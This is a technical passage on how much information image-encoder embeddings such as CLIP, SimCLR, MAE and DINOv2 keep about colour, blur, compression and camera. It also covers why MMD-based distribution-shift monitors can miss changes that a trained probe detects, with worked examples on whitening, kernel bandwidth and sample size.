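The caption can be seen as taking the place of the second augmented view. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" seldom mentions that the picture is slightly out of focus, and hardly any caption names the scanner or the compression level. Encoding these details in the image embedding can't help match the image to its caption, and it moves the image embedding away from the caption embedding. Under the distinction between content and style, everything that captions leave out is style, so training should discard it. The theorem doesn't prove this, because it assumes that the same process generates both views from the same hidden variables, and people don't write captions that way.

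The rival prediction is that blur and camera characteristics could survive in a large image-text embedding because nothing removes them. SimCLR trains its network to match copies of one photograph that differ in blur or colour, but an image-text encoder trained with few strong augmentations seldom has to do this. The only pressure to ignore blur then comes from different photographs with similar captions, which also differ in many other ways.

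The predictions differ most for properties that captions hardly ever mention, such as compression level or camera model. Captions do sometimes mention colour or framing, as in "black-and-white photo" or "close-up", and a radiology report may state that the X-ray came from a portable machine, so such information can survive under either argument. If training discards what captions omit, a probe should do much worse on compression level or camera model than on colour, and worst of all at the final layer, whose output training compares directly with the caption. If the lack of strong augmentations determines what the encoder keeps, a probe should recover compression level and camera model too, and should do so better than a probe on a contrastive encoder trained with heavy colour changes and blur.

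## Measuring what an embedding still reveals about colour, blur, style and camera

An engineer can guess at an encoder's blind spots from its list of augmentations, but those guesses need testing, as do the predictions for caption-trained encoders, which contradict each other. To test them with a probe, the engineer alters images in a known way, embeds them, and trains the probe to identify the alteration from the embeddings. This needs no outcome labels because the engineer already knows the alteration made to each image.

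### The probe procedure

Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023), in *Substance or Style*, probed six encoders this way. An engineer can adapt their method to a deployment site:

1. Gather images from the site and divide them by patient or photographer into training, validation and test sets. Keep all versions of one image in the same set, because a probe that has memorised particular pictures gives a misleading score.
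2. Apply each alteration to every image, at strengths that could occur at the site, and keep the unaltered version as a class of its own.
3. Pass every version through the monitor's own preprocessing and frozen encoder, then keep only the embeddings. Fine-tuning the encoder at this stage could add information that the monitor's encoder lacks.
4. Train a linear classifier to name the alteration, then a network with one hidden layer.
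5. Score both on the test set, for each alteration separately, and compare the scores with chance.

Guessing among $K$ equally common classes is right $1/K$ of the time. If one class is more common than the rest, always guessing that class does better, which is why the guessing rate for greyscale in Chen and colleagues' SimCLR results was 80%.

### What a score can show

Take one change, and a test set in which half the images have undergone it. A probe answers "altered" whenever an embedding falls in some set $A$, so its expected accuracy is

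$$\tfrac12\,[1-P_\phi(A)]+\tfrac12\,Q_\phi(A)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,[Q_\phi(A)-P_\phi(A)].$$

The total variation distance between the two distributions of embeddings is the largest value that the last bracket can take over all possible sets. It is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they don't overlap. A probe that scores 60% on new images therefore shows, apart from sampling error, that the distance is at least 0.2, which rules out a strict blind spot. On 1,000 independent test images, guessing usually scores between about 47% and 53%, so a score of 52% does not rule out a strict blind spot.

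A low score gives no such guarantee, because a better probe might have found a better set $A$. Rashtchian and colleagues grade the result by how much processing it takes to recover the alteration. The information is readily accessible if a linear probe succeeds, and present but spread across the embedding if only a deeper network does. The encoder is invariant to the alteration only if no amount of processing can recover it, and since nobody can try every network, calling an encoder invariant remains a judgement.

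A high score doesn't show that the monitor's two-sample test would detect the change, or that the change harms the task model. It also applies only to the strengths of change that were measured. An embedding that reveals severe compression may not reveal the slight compression that a software update introduces.

With real cameras or scanners, a probe can also identify the device from the subjects of the images, because photographs from different cameras usually show different things. This problem does not arise when the engineer applies every alteration to the same images, since the classes then differ only in the alteration.

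An average over many alterations can hide a complete failure on one of them. In a test with 31 classes, misclassifying every example of one class lowers average accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points.

### Thirty alterations and six encoders

Rashtchian and colleagues applied 30 alterations to ImageNet photographs and kept the originals as a 31st class, so random guessing would be right 3.2% of the time. Their probe had one hidden layer of 2,048 units. The encoders date from 2020 to 2022, so the result is early, but the study covers more kinds of alteration than most.

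Most of the alterations were severe, because the researchers wanted a trained person to be able to name them every time. They included recompression at JPEG quality 10 to 15 (75 to 95 is ordinary), motion blur of 5 or 10 pixels, Gaussian noise at two strengths, rotation, a crop to one quarter of the picture, overlaid text, and repainting in the style of a given picture. An error therefore suggests that the embedding lacks the information, not that the change was invisible.

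In another experiment, they grouped the alterations into nine categories, such as noise, recolouring and style transfer, and trained the probe on only some of the alterations in each. The probe then had to assign alterations it had not seen to the right category, where guessing would score 10%. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Encoder | Training | 30 known alterations | New: dithering | New: greyscale and hue | New: shifted lines | New: styles |
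|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | Masking, contrastive learning and noise prediction | 98.3 | 86.3 | 22.8 | 2.6 | 49.3 |
| MAE | Masked autoencoder | 97.7 | 94.7 | 21.7 | 4.1 | 28.9 |
| ALIGN | Captions | 96.7 | 85.7 | 30.3 | 3.2 | 69.6 |
| CLIP | Captions | 96.5 | 76.6 | 51.8 | 9.8 | 86.2 |
| Supervised | Class labels | 94.1 | 61.1 | 50.7 | 12.0 | 41.9 |
| SimCLR | Contrastive learning | 93.1 | 59.6 | 33.1 | 7.0 | 54.3 |

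Every encoder scored far above chance on known alterations. CAN, MAE and SimCLR shared a network design and a training set of 300 million images, so the differences between their scores mostly reflect how they were trained. CAN and MAE, which learn by filling in masked images, kept the most information about the alterations, as their objective would suggest. The other three encoders differ in design and training data as well as training method, so small gaps between them are hard to interpret.

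SimCLR's errors were mainly on colour changes. When every hue was rotated by 64 degrees, the probe mistook 45% of the pictures for unaltered ones. It also made many errors on pictures that had been brightened or made more saturated. The hue confusion alone accounts for about 1.5 of the 7 points SimCLR lost, so its 93% average doesn't show a serious weakness on a kind of change that a new white-balance setting might resemble.

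SimCLR also trains with Gaussian blur, yet its probe identified blurred pictures about as well as the other encoders' probes did. The strengths of the changes may partly explain this. A hue shift of 64 degrees is within the 72-degree range that Chen and colleagues used in training. The test blur had a radius of 3 to 5 or 7 to 9 pixels, and if radius here means standard deviation, as it does in one of the image libraries the researchers used, even the weakest blur exceeded Chen and colleagues' maximum of 2. Different developers trained this copy of SimCLR, perhaps with other settings. Still, the result is only weak evidence that SimCLR's embeddings reveal the mild blur used in training, and it fits Ericsson and Gouk's finding that invariance to blur breaks down beyond the training range.

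CLIP and ALIGN did worse than CAN and MAE on motion blur. Rashtchian and colleagues suggest that captions seldom describe it.

The study also found that an embedding can hold information about both the object and the corruption, so an encoder whose classifications survive corruption has not necessarily discarded information about it. A classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings recognised the object in 71.6% of altered pictures, more than with any other encoder, and a probe still identified 96.5% of the alterations. When the researchers trained one small network to identify both the object and the alteration, object recognition barely changed.

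### Alterations that the probe never saw

Some scores in the columns for new alterations are below chance, but they do not indicate that the encoders are blind to those alterations. In the shifted-lines test, the researchers moved alternate rows or columns of pixels a short distance in opposite directions. Probes on four of the encoders classified fewer than 8% of these pictures correctly, and often classified the altered pictures as normal.

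The bonfire style shows why this isn't evidence of invariance. A probe on MAE that was not trained on images restyled after a photograph of a bonfire put none of them in the style category. In the 31-class experiment, where this restyling was its own class, MAE's total error was so low that the probe must have classified at least 28% of these images correctly, even if every mistake fell on that class. MAE's embedding does register the bonfire style, but differently from the styles on which the first probe was trained.

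CLIP was much better at this kind of generalisation. Its probe recognised 86% of pictures in new styles, and its worst result on any new style was 52%. SimCLR, the best of the encoders trained without captions, averaged 54%, with results from 2% to almost 100% depending on the style. Perhaps training on captions such as "an oil painting" leads an encoder to place different artistic styles near one another.

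A probe trained on foreseen alterations is therefore unreliable for monitoring unforeseen ones, which it tends to classify as unaltered. If the probe scores low on a new alteration, the engineer should add that alteration to the probe's training set, then retrain and retest it before concluding that the encoder is at fault.

### Encoder output against projection head

Rashtchian and colleagues also used the 31-class task to compare the output of SimCLR's encoder, a vector of 1,024 numbers, with that of its projection head, a vector of 128.

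| Probe | Encoder output (%) | Projection head (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.2 | 72.2 |
| One hidden layer, 128 units | 90.7 | 75.8 |
| One hidden layer, about 16,000 units | 93.6 | 82.8 |

Moving the linear probe to the head lowers its score by 16 points. Adding a large hidden layer to the probe recovers some of this loss, so the head makes part of the information harder to read without destroying it.

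Some of the gap could come from length alone, since a longer vector can hold more information. The 128-unit probe partly controls for this by reducing the encoder's output to 128 numbers before classifying it, and the gap is still 15 points. However, the probe learns this reduction specifically to identify alterations, and the head was not trained to do that. Reducing the encoder's output to 128 numbers without using the labels would have been a stricter comparison.

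These results agree with Chen and colleagues' finding that there is far more information before the projection head than after it. They fit less well with von Kügelgen and colleagues' finding that earlier layers add little information about style.

An encoder also loses information about processing in its own layers, well before any head. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) attached probes to each of the five blocks of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. Probes on the second block already predicted compression and resizing well. Accuracy rose again at the third block and then fell in the deeper blocks. An engineer whose probe fails on the last layer can therefore try a middle layer of the same network before looking for another encoder.

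### Compression and camera traces in 47 encoders

Updates to deployed cameras and scanners are usually subtler than the alterations in the 2023 study. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) probed 24 image-text encoders, 11 encoders trained on class labels and 12 self-supervised encoders for traces of image differences that people often cannot see.

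| Property | Values to tell apart | Random guess (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 75, 85 or 95, with colour stored at full or reduced resolution | 16.7 |
| Sharpening | None, moderate or strong | 33.3 |
| Resizing | Half, original or double size | 33.3 |
| Interpolation | Four ways of computing the new pixels in a resized image | 25.0 |
| Camera make | 9 manufacturers | 11.1 |
| Camera model | 88 models | 1.1 |
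| Exposure time | 16 settings | 6.3 |
| Aperture | 17 settings | 5.9 |
| ISO (sensor sensitivity) | 16 settings | 6.3 |
| Focal length | 13 settings | 7.7 |

They also tested whether a probe could tell smartphones from other cameras, and 12 smartphone models from one another.

For each processing property, Ramos and colleagues assigned every training image a random value, processed the image accordingly, and trained a linear probe to predict the value from the embedding. They then processed every test image with each possible value in turn and averaged the probe's accuracy across these values and over ten random assignments. They did this on ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals.

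Image-text encoders kept the most information about how images had been processed. On ImageNet, the better ones scored above 80% on compression, sharpening and resizing. An image-text encoder built on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, scored highest on every processing property. Several ConvNeXt encoders trained on class labels also scored highly, so architecture probably matters as well as training. Self-supervised encoders generally scored lowest. Interpolation was the hardest property for every group, though the best encoders scored well above 25%.

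The 12 self-supervised encoders that Ramos and colleagues tested were all versions of DINO, DINOv2 or MoCo v3, which train on strongly augmented views. They tested no masked autoencoders, and in Rashtchian and colleagues' study, encoders trained by masking kept more information about input changes than image-text encoders did. The ranking therefore may not apply to all training without labels.

### Separating the camera from the subject

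Testing whether an embedding reveals camera settings requires real photographs. Ramos and colleagues built FlickrExif, a dataset of 356,459 Flickr photographs taken between 2000 and 2024, with the settings each camera recorded in the file. They included at most ten photographs per photographer per month, and no photographer appeared in both the training and test sets.

People photograph birds with long lenses and kitchens with short ones, so a probe could predict focal length from the subject of a picture. To prevent this, the researchers masked the central 95% of each picture, leaving a thin border from which encoders could no longer identify the objects in ImageNet pictures. Probes still predicted the camera properties well above chance. Random guessing scores 11.1% on the make of camera, while every image-text encoder exceeded 20% and some passed 30%. Some label-trained encoders scored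 below 20%, and no self-supervised encoder exceeded 30%.

The encoder groups differed less in accuracy on camera properties than on processing, and a self-supervised encoder was the most accurate on a few properties. Accuracy also rose when the researchers removed the mask, which confirms that subject matter helps predict camera settings. The masked results probably understate how much information an embedding contains about the camera, since the mask removes most of the camera's traces along with the birds.

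A second collection, PairCams, controls for the subject without a mask. Each of its 730 pairs of photographs shows the same object or scene from the same angle, taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. The task was to find a photograph's partner among pictures of other things by embedding similarity. Every encoder did worse when those other pictures came from the same type of camera as the query than when they came from the other type, and the image-text encoders dropped the most. One encoder fell from almost perfect to below 85%.

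In this retrieval test, the camera changed which images were nearest, with no probe to train. This shows more than a probe's success would, because a trained probe may rely on a faint trace in one direction of the embedding. Ramos and colleagues found the same on unmasked FlickrExif photographs by counting how many of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of device (smartphone or not).

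| Encoder | Training | Neighbours from the same type of device (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L/14, 336 pixels) | Captions | 70.0 |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | Captions | 59.0 |
| MoCo v3 (ViT-B) | Self-supervised | 58.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Class labels | 57.1 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-L/14) | Self-supervised | 54.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | Class labels | 53.1 |

If both device types are equally common, an embedding with no information about the device would score about 50%. CLIP scores well above MoCo v3, but SigLIP scores only slightly above it. Two caption-trained encoders can differ far more from each other than one of them does from a self-supervised encoder, so an engineer needs to measure the exact weights in use.

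Image processing also affected the similarity between embeddings. In one experiment, the researchers compressed a test image in the same way as training images of other classes, but differently from training images of its own class. A nearest-neighbour classifier then made many more mistakes with the most sensitive encoders. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing.

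### Adding augmentations to an image-text encoder

Encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2 differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why one keeps more traces of the camera, so Ramos and colleagues changed only the augmentations. They trained two versions of an image-text model, a ViT-B/32, on YFCC15M, which contains about 15 million captioned photographs. One version used the default settings of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, which include no strong augmentation. The other added the colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur that DINOv2 uses. Each run lasted 32 epochs with batches of about 32,000 images. They repeated the comparison starting from an encoder already trained on LAION-2B, a set of two billion captioned images.

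From either starting point, the augmentations made a probe much less accurate at predicting compression, sharpening and the other processing properties, and greatly reduced the influence of processing on object recognition. Accuracy on camera properties also tended to fall, but the drop was smaller and less consistent.

None of the added augmentations was compression, sharpening or resizing, so this loss could not have been predicted from a list of augmentations. By the content-style theorem, compression should even count as content, since two views cut from one file share its compression history. Compression information is probably lost because blur and colour changes damage the faint pixel patterns that compression leaves, so a network can't rely on those patterns to match views. Ericsson and Gouk saw a similar effect on sharpening.

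Stojnić and colleagues tried the same idea with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. Adding blur alone noticeably reduced the traces of processing but had little effect on camera traces. Adding colour changes, greyscale and blur together reduced both by a large factor. So the combination that best hides a colour shift from a monitor also tends to hide compression and camera changes.

Stojnić and colleagues also reduced such traces after training, by adding a single linear layer to each encoder and training it to stop a probe from predicting JPEG settings. The layer made CLIP, SigLIP and other encoders less sensitive to compression, and to properties it had not been trained on, while object recognition stayed the same or improved slightly. An encoder with such a layer would suit a task model but would be a worse choice for the shift monitor running alongside it.

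### Which prediction about captions held up

Both studies found that CLIP's final embedding still reveals compression and the make of camera, which captions omit. Training compares this embedding directly with the caption, so if training discarded whatever captions omit, the loss of information should be greatest there. Image-text encoders revealed more about image processing than strongly augmented self-supervised ones, as expected under the rival explanation, and adding augmentations to an image-text model removed much of the advantage. The evidence favours that explanation, in which these traces survive because nothing in training removes them.

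Two findings do not fit that view well. CLIP and ALIGN were relatively poor at recognising motion blur, as the caption argument would predict, although their overall scores rule out a complete failure. SigLIP encodes less about JPEG compression than other image-text encoders do, even though it was trained without heavy augmentation. Ramos and colleagues cite SigLIP as a reason to keep looking for other causes.

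In a follow-up study, Stojnić and colleagues argue that training on captions or labels can reward an encoder for keeping camera traces, because certain subjects tend to be photographed with certain cameras. In a large set of captioned web images, football pictures had longer focal lengths than pictures of building plots, and pictures of weddings and eyewear differed in aperture. Even if a caption about football doesn't mention the lens, traces of a long lens in the image make football more likely. Such details can therefore help to match an image with its caption, contrary to the assumption behind the caption argument.

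The best evidence for this comes from encoders trained on labels. Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet with 22 JPEG settings and varied how strongly each setting correlated with object class. When the settings were random, a probe on the trained encoder identified them barely better than chance. The probe's accuracy rose as the correlation strengthened, and the same happened for resizing, camera make and aperture. Random recompression may also act as augmentation, so the low starting accuracy has more than one possible cause, but the steady rise is hard to explain without the correlation.

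The evidence is weaker for image-text training. The researchers trained models on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images that differed in how strongly topic was associated with camera settings. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 for the three sets. Camera differences interfered most with recognition when the association was strongest, but probe accuracy showed no clear pattern.

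The correlation account could still hold for SigLIP if subject and compression were less closely linked in its training images, but neither study measured this. Similar correlations could matter in medicine. If a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine, an encoder trained on radiology reports may keep traces of that machine, even where the reports don't name it.

### Changes that these probes did not cover

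Between them, the two probing studies leave out several of the changes that most concern a monitor:

- **Contrast curves.** Rashtchian and colleagues shifted lightness up and down, and Ramos and colleagues sharpened. Neither varied contrast itself, which was the change in the hypothetical mammography update.
- **White balance.** The hue shifts in the 2023 study imitate it poorly, because they leave grey surfaces grey, and the PairCams photographers left white balance on automatic.
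- **Mild blur and mild colour shifts.** The 2023 study tested strong versions, and the 2025 study tested neither as a property in its own right.
- **Small changes of framing.** The only crop in the 31-class test kept a quarter of the picture, far more drastic than a technician who stands slightly closer.
- **Software updates to one device.** Telling a Canon from a smartphone is a different problem from telling one version of a Canon's software from the next.
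- **Medical images.** Both studies used ordinary photographs. An X-ray has no hue to shift, and its scanner may leave traces unlike those of a camera.

Masked autoencoders are promising for a shift monitor because of their results on severe alterations, but there is a gap in the evidence on how they respond to subtle processing. An engineer could test one with Ramos and colleagues' public code.

### Why raw distances from two encoders are not comparable

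Some engineers skip the probe and measure how far a change moves the embeddings. This can rank changes by size within one encoder, but the raw distances are not comparable across encoders because each encoder has its own scale. For example, multiplying all of an encoder's outputs by ten makes every Euclidean distance ten times larger but adds no information.

Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, published distances for the same pictures in two encoders. They took 40 driving photographs from clear days and used six tools to add fog, rain, snow or darkness. Then they measured how far the results lay from real photographs of those conditions, in the embeddings of CLIP and of DINOv3. Their measure starts from the Mahalanobis distance,

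$$d_k(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}(h-\mu_k)},$$

where $h$ is the embedding of an edited picture, and $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the mean and covariance of the embeddings of real photographs in condition $k$. From this they subtract the same distance computed for all the bad-weather and night photographs together, which cancels features that every road scene shares.

| Editing tool | CLIP | DINOv3 | DINOv3 divided by CLIP |
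|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-Image-1 | 46.5 | 96.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 53.7 | 85.4 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.8 | 105.9 | 1.8 |
| Flux Kontext | 99.9 | 144.5 | 1.4 |
| imgaug | 201.5 | 307.1 | 1.5 |
| albumentations | 299.6 | 379.3 | 1.3 |

The DINOv3 distances are larger in every row, but this doesn't make DINOv3 the more sensitive encoder because, as Ruck and colleagues note, the size of the measure depends on the number of dimensions and the fitted covariance. For a point drawn from the fitted distribution, the squared Mahalanobis distance equals the number of dimensions on average, so an ordinary embedding lies about 28 from the centre in CLIP's 768 dimensions and 32 in DINOv3's 1,024. The inverse covariance also magnifies movement in directions where real photographs hardly vary, and these directions differ between the encoders. Concatenating the two embeddings gave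 a distance of 178.1 for the GPT-Image-1 pictures, more than the sum of the two separate distances.

No single conversion factor would help either, because the ratio in the last column varies from 1.3 to 2.1.

A fairer comparison asks how large a distance is relative to the variation among unchanged images in the same encoder:

$$s=\frac{D-\bar D_0}{\mathrm{sd}(D_0)}.$$

Here $D$ is the distance for the changed images, and $\bar D_0$ and $\mathrm{sd}(D_0)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances for unchanged ones. To judge a monitor, an engineer would compute $D_0$ from many pairs of unchanged sets, with one set in each pair the size of the monitor's reference set and the other the size of its window. A permutation test does something similar automatically, since it computes its threshold from the embeddings it is testing.

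For the night pictures, CLIP seems to respond more than DINOv3 in raw distance, but less once the distances are scaled by the spread among real photographs. Flux Kontext's versions lay 219.8 from real night photographs in CLIP and 188.6 in DINOv3. Ruck and colleagues also measured 100 real night photographs that they had kept out of the fitting. These averaged 2.0 in CLIP and 2.4 in DINOv3, and the published confidence intervals imply standard deviations of very roughly 9.7 and 6.9. The Flux pictures are therefore about 22 standard deviations above the held-out average in CLIP and 27 in DINOv3.

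Dividing by the average baseline distance is a simpler correction, but it is unreliable because that average can be close to zero. With CLIP, the distance for Qwen's rain pictures was 45.5 times the baseline and the distance for its snow pictures was only 3.9 times, although the distances themselves were similar, at 9.1 and 6.3. The rain baseline was just 0.2, and its confidence interval included zero.

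The GPT-Image-1 pictures were closest to real photographs in CLIP, but the Qwen pictures were closest in DINOv3. Scaling can't remove this disagreement, because dividing all of an encoder's distances by one number doesn't change their order. The two encoders must therefore weigh features of the pictures differently.

Even within one encoder, the distance depends on which output the engineer uses. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (Hill, 2026), a single-author preprint, used DINOv2 to separate deliberately perturbed images from harmlessly edited ones. DINOv2 gives one vector for the whole image and one for each small patch. When the harmless edits included a centre crop, distances between matching patches separated the groups poorly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.75, because the crop had moved the image content to different patches. Distances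 between whole-image vectors scored 0.989.

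## Why a test can miss what a trained probe can read

A probe can identify almost every altered image while a two-sample test on the same embeddings detects no shift, because only the probe learns from labels which direction separates altered images from unaltered ones. MMD with a fixed kernel compares images by the overall distance between their embeddings, and the directions in which ordinary images vary most contribute most to that distance.

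### A constructed example

Suppose an embedding has 32 independent, normally distributed directions. In 31 of them, the standard deviation across images is 1, and in the last it is 0.05. A software update moves every image by 0.2 in the last direction and changes nothing else.

The best linear probe gives no weight to the 31 wide directions and has its threshold halfway along the shift, at 0.1. That is two standard deviations from the centre of each group, so the probe classifies $\Phi(0.1/0.05)=\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%, of images correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

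The test uses the kernel $\exp(-\|h-\tilde h\|^2/2\sigma)$ with $\sigma=62$. Each wide direction adds 2 to the average squared distance between two unchanged images, for a total of about 62, so this is close to the usual median rule for choosing $\sigma$. The average similarity of two images from the same set is

$$A=\Big(1+\tfrac{2}{62}\Big)^{-31/2}\Big(1+\tfrac{0.005}{62}\Big)^{-1/2}\approx 0.611.$$

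For one image from each set, the shift multiplies this by $\exp(-0.2^2/(2\times 62.005))$, or 0.99968. The expected squared MMD is therefore

$$2A\,(1-0.99968)\approx 0.00039.$$

Chance differences between the sets have to be smaller than this for the test to work. With no shift, $m$ reference images and $n$ incoming ones, the standard deviation of the estimate is approximately

$$\sqrt{2v}\,\Big(\frac1m+\frac1n\Big),\qquad v=\mathbb E[\kappa(h,h')^2]-2\,\mathbb E[\kappa(h,h')\,\kappa(h,h'')]+A^2,$$

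where $h$, $h'$ and $h''$ are three independent embeddings. If $s_i$ is the standard deviation in direction $i$, the first average is the product over all directions of $(1+4s_i^2/\sigma)^{-1/2}$, and the second is the product of $(1+s_i^2/\sigma)^{-1/2}(1+3s_i^2/\sigma)^{-1/2}$. In numbers, $v=0.37941-2(0.37512)+0.37370\approx 0.00287$. With 500 images a side the standard deviation is 0.00030.

The shift moves the statistic by only 1.3 standard deviations. Because the null distribution is slightly skewed, a test at the 5% level requires a value of about 1.8 standard deviations. The test therefore detects the update about 29% of the time.

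The test does poorly because the update changes the distances between images far less than they already vary. The squared distance between two unchanged images averages 62 and varies by about 16 from pair to pair, while the update adds 0.04 to the average across the two sets.

A simpler formula gives nearly the same answer and makes it easy to compare designs. With the dot product as kernel, MMD compares only the means. If $\delta$ is the vector by which the mean moves, then with $n$ images a side the expected statistic, in null standard deviations, is

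$$R=\frac{n\,\|\delta\|^2}{\sqrt{8\sum_i s_i^4}}.$$

The ratio here is $500\times0.04/\sqrt{8\times31}$, or 1.27. High-variance directions increase the denominator through the fourth power of their standard deviation, even if the update doesn't change them.

### How many components to keep

If the monitor keeps only the leading 31 principal components, its power falls to the false-alarm rate of 5%. Those components explain 99.99% of the variance among the reference images but contain none of the shift. The two sets therefore have the same distribution in those components, so the update is a strict blind spot.

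Discarding the narrow direction hardly reduces the noise either, since $0.05^4$ is negligible next to 31. For a test on unscaled embeddings, the reduction mainly saves computation and storage. Keeping 32 of 2,048 directions saves a lot of both, but the choice of directions reflects how patients' images differ from one another, which may be unrelated to how a scanner changes them.

Keeping more components restores any signal they contain. To measure the signal lost at a given cut-off, an engineer can apply a simulated change to a few hundred images, average the displacements of their embeddings, and calculate what share of the average displacement's squared length the kept components retain. In the example, a monitor that keeps all 32 components still has only the weak signal calculated above, so strengthening that signal requires another remedy.

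### Whitening

Whitening rotates and rescales the embeddings so that the directions are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. This turns the shift of 0.2 into a shift of 4. With the kernel constant set to 64, the expected squared MMD rises from 0.00039 to 0.14 while the null standard deviation stays near 0.0003, so the test is almost certain to detect the update.

The result depends on which images are used to estimate the scaling. If an engineer whitens each set with its own mean and covariance, both sets end up with the same mean and the shift disappears. Estimating the covariance from both sets together only shrinks the shift. The shift itself raises the standard deviation along the last direction from 0.05 to about 0.11, so the rescaled shift is 1.8 instead of 4. Estimating the scaling from separate reference images avoids the problem.

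Whitening requires a good covariance estimate, which is hard to get for long embeddings. Hotelling's test, the classical comparison of two means, weights each direction by the inverse covariance and so whitens implicitly. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs for Kernel and Distance based High Dimensional Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2015) cites an earlier proof that the test's power drops to the false-alarm rate as the number of dimensions approaches the number of samples. Beyond that point, the estimated covariance has no inverse. The 2,000 reference X-rays in the shift-identification study would be too few to whiten all 2,048 numbers from a ResNet-50.

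Even with a perfect estimate, whitening can weaken the test because it gives directions that contain only noise the same weight as all the others. If a change moves the mean by half a standard deviation and each sample has 500 images, $R$ is 7.8 when the monitor whitens 32 directions and 1.0 when it whitens 2,048. Whitening also magnifies harmless changes in narrow directions. Whitening a moderate number of components is often a sensible compromise, provided that the engineer has checked that those components preserve the relevant changes.

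Thresholds from textbook formulas are unreliable after whitening, but permutation tests do not depend on those formulas. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) found that the lengths of whitened foundation-model embeddings were six times as dispersed as the formula implies. Ranking images by length still worked for detection, but the formula's thresholds were wrong by a factor of $10^{31}$. Tests on single coordinates had not revealed the problem, partly because the whitening used the same data as the tests.

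### Kernel bandwidth

Changing the kernel constant $\sigma$ in the example, with everything else fixed, gives these results:

| $\sigma$ | Expected squared MMD, in null standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 31 | 1.32 |
| 62 | 1.30 |
| Very large | 1.27 |

No kernel width in the table makes the shift easy to detect. A very wide kernel makes the test behave like a comparison of means, and a narrow one is worse because it gives almost every pair of images a similarity near zero.

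The flat stretch at the bottom agrees with theory. Ramdas and colleagues prove that, for a difference in means in high dimensions, the power of the Gaussian-kernel test doesn't depend on the bandwidth once it exceeds the value set by the median rule. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) had already proved a similar result for a faster version of the test, but notes that the result may not hold for other kernels and other kinds of change.

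Bandwidth matters a great deal for some of those other changes. In *How fine a change can moments see?*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Kaleche (2026) deformed sets of real embeddings at known scales and looked for the kernel bandwidth that best detected each change. The best bandwidth was close to the scale of the change, with a median ratio of 1.12 over 26 measurements. In a harder test, an adversary altered the embeddings while evading checks on their mean, covariance, local density and fourth moments. Only a kernel test with a matched bandwidth still detected the change.

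The rule does not carry over to a small shift in one narrow direction. In the constructed example, a width of 0.2 corresponds to $\sigma=0.04$. The wide directions put two ordinary images about 7.9 apart, so a kernel with this $\sigma$ would treat nearly all pairs as completely dissimilar.

An engineer can also choose the width from data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, choose the kernel that maximises the ratio of the estimated squared MMD to its estimated standard deviation under the shift. With large samples, maximising this ratio approximately maximises the test's power. The final test needs different images from those used to choose the width, so fewer remain for detection. A single width for all directions also cannot correct a mismatch between them.

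### Sample size and the larger reference set

More images reduce the noise without changing the encoder or the kernel. The figures below are for the constructed shift with $\sigma=62$.

| Reference images | Incoming images | Approximate power (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 13 |
| 500 | 500 | 29 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 79 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 97 |

Increasing the reference set from 500 to 2,000 images doubles the test's power without making the monitor wait for more incoming images. But with 500 incoming images, even an unlimited reference set gives only about the same power as 1,000 images in each set, because the noise in the incoming images remains. Any further gain requires a longer window of incoming images, which delays the alarm.

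A larger sample also makes unimportant differences statistically significant. A seasonal change in the mix of patients may stay below the threshold with 500 images but exceed it with 5,000. A reference set that spans several years to reach the desired size may also include images from older software versions, which no longer represent the conditions under which the developers validated the model.

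### Changes in spread

The constructed update moves the mean, but a comparison of means misses any change that alters only the spread of the embeddings.

In *Mint*, Bao, Deng and He (2025) applied 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths to small photographs in 100 classes. For every kind, CLIP's embeddings moved closer together as the corruption grew stronger, both within classes and between them. Across all 76 settings, including the clean images, the spread between class averages correlated with CLIP's accuracy at 0.98. The spread can therefore carry information about CLIP's performance as well as about the input.

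This doesn't mean that the mean stays still. CLIP's embeddings have length 1, so with classes of equal size their total spread is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|z_i-\bar z\|^2=1-\|\bar z\|^2,$$

where $z_i$ are the embeddings and $\bar z$ is their mean. If the total spread falls, the mean must get longer. A comparison of raw means can respond to that, but not if the monitor has first centred each set on its own mean, or if it compares only the directions of the two means.

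Even raw means can miss a change in how the spread is divided. Bao and colleagues explain their finding with a model of two equally common classes, in which the encoder's signal has four parts: class features, other image content, a common displacement caused by the corruption, and random noise. At corruption strength $s$, the spread between classes tends to

$$V_{\text{between}}=\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+d_{\text{irr}}+s^2\|\delta_c\|^2+s^2d_{\text{noise}}}.$$

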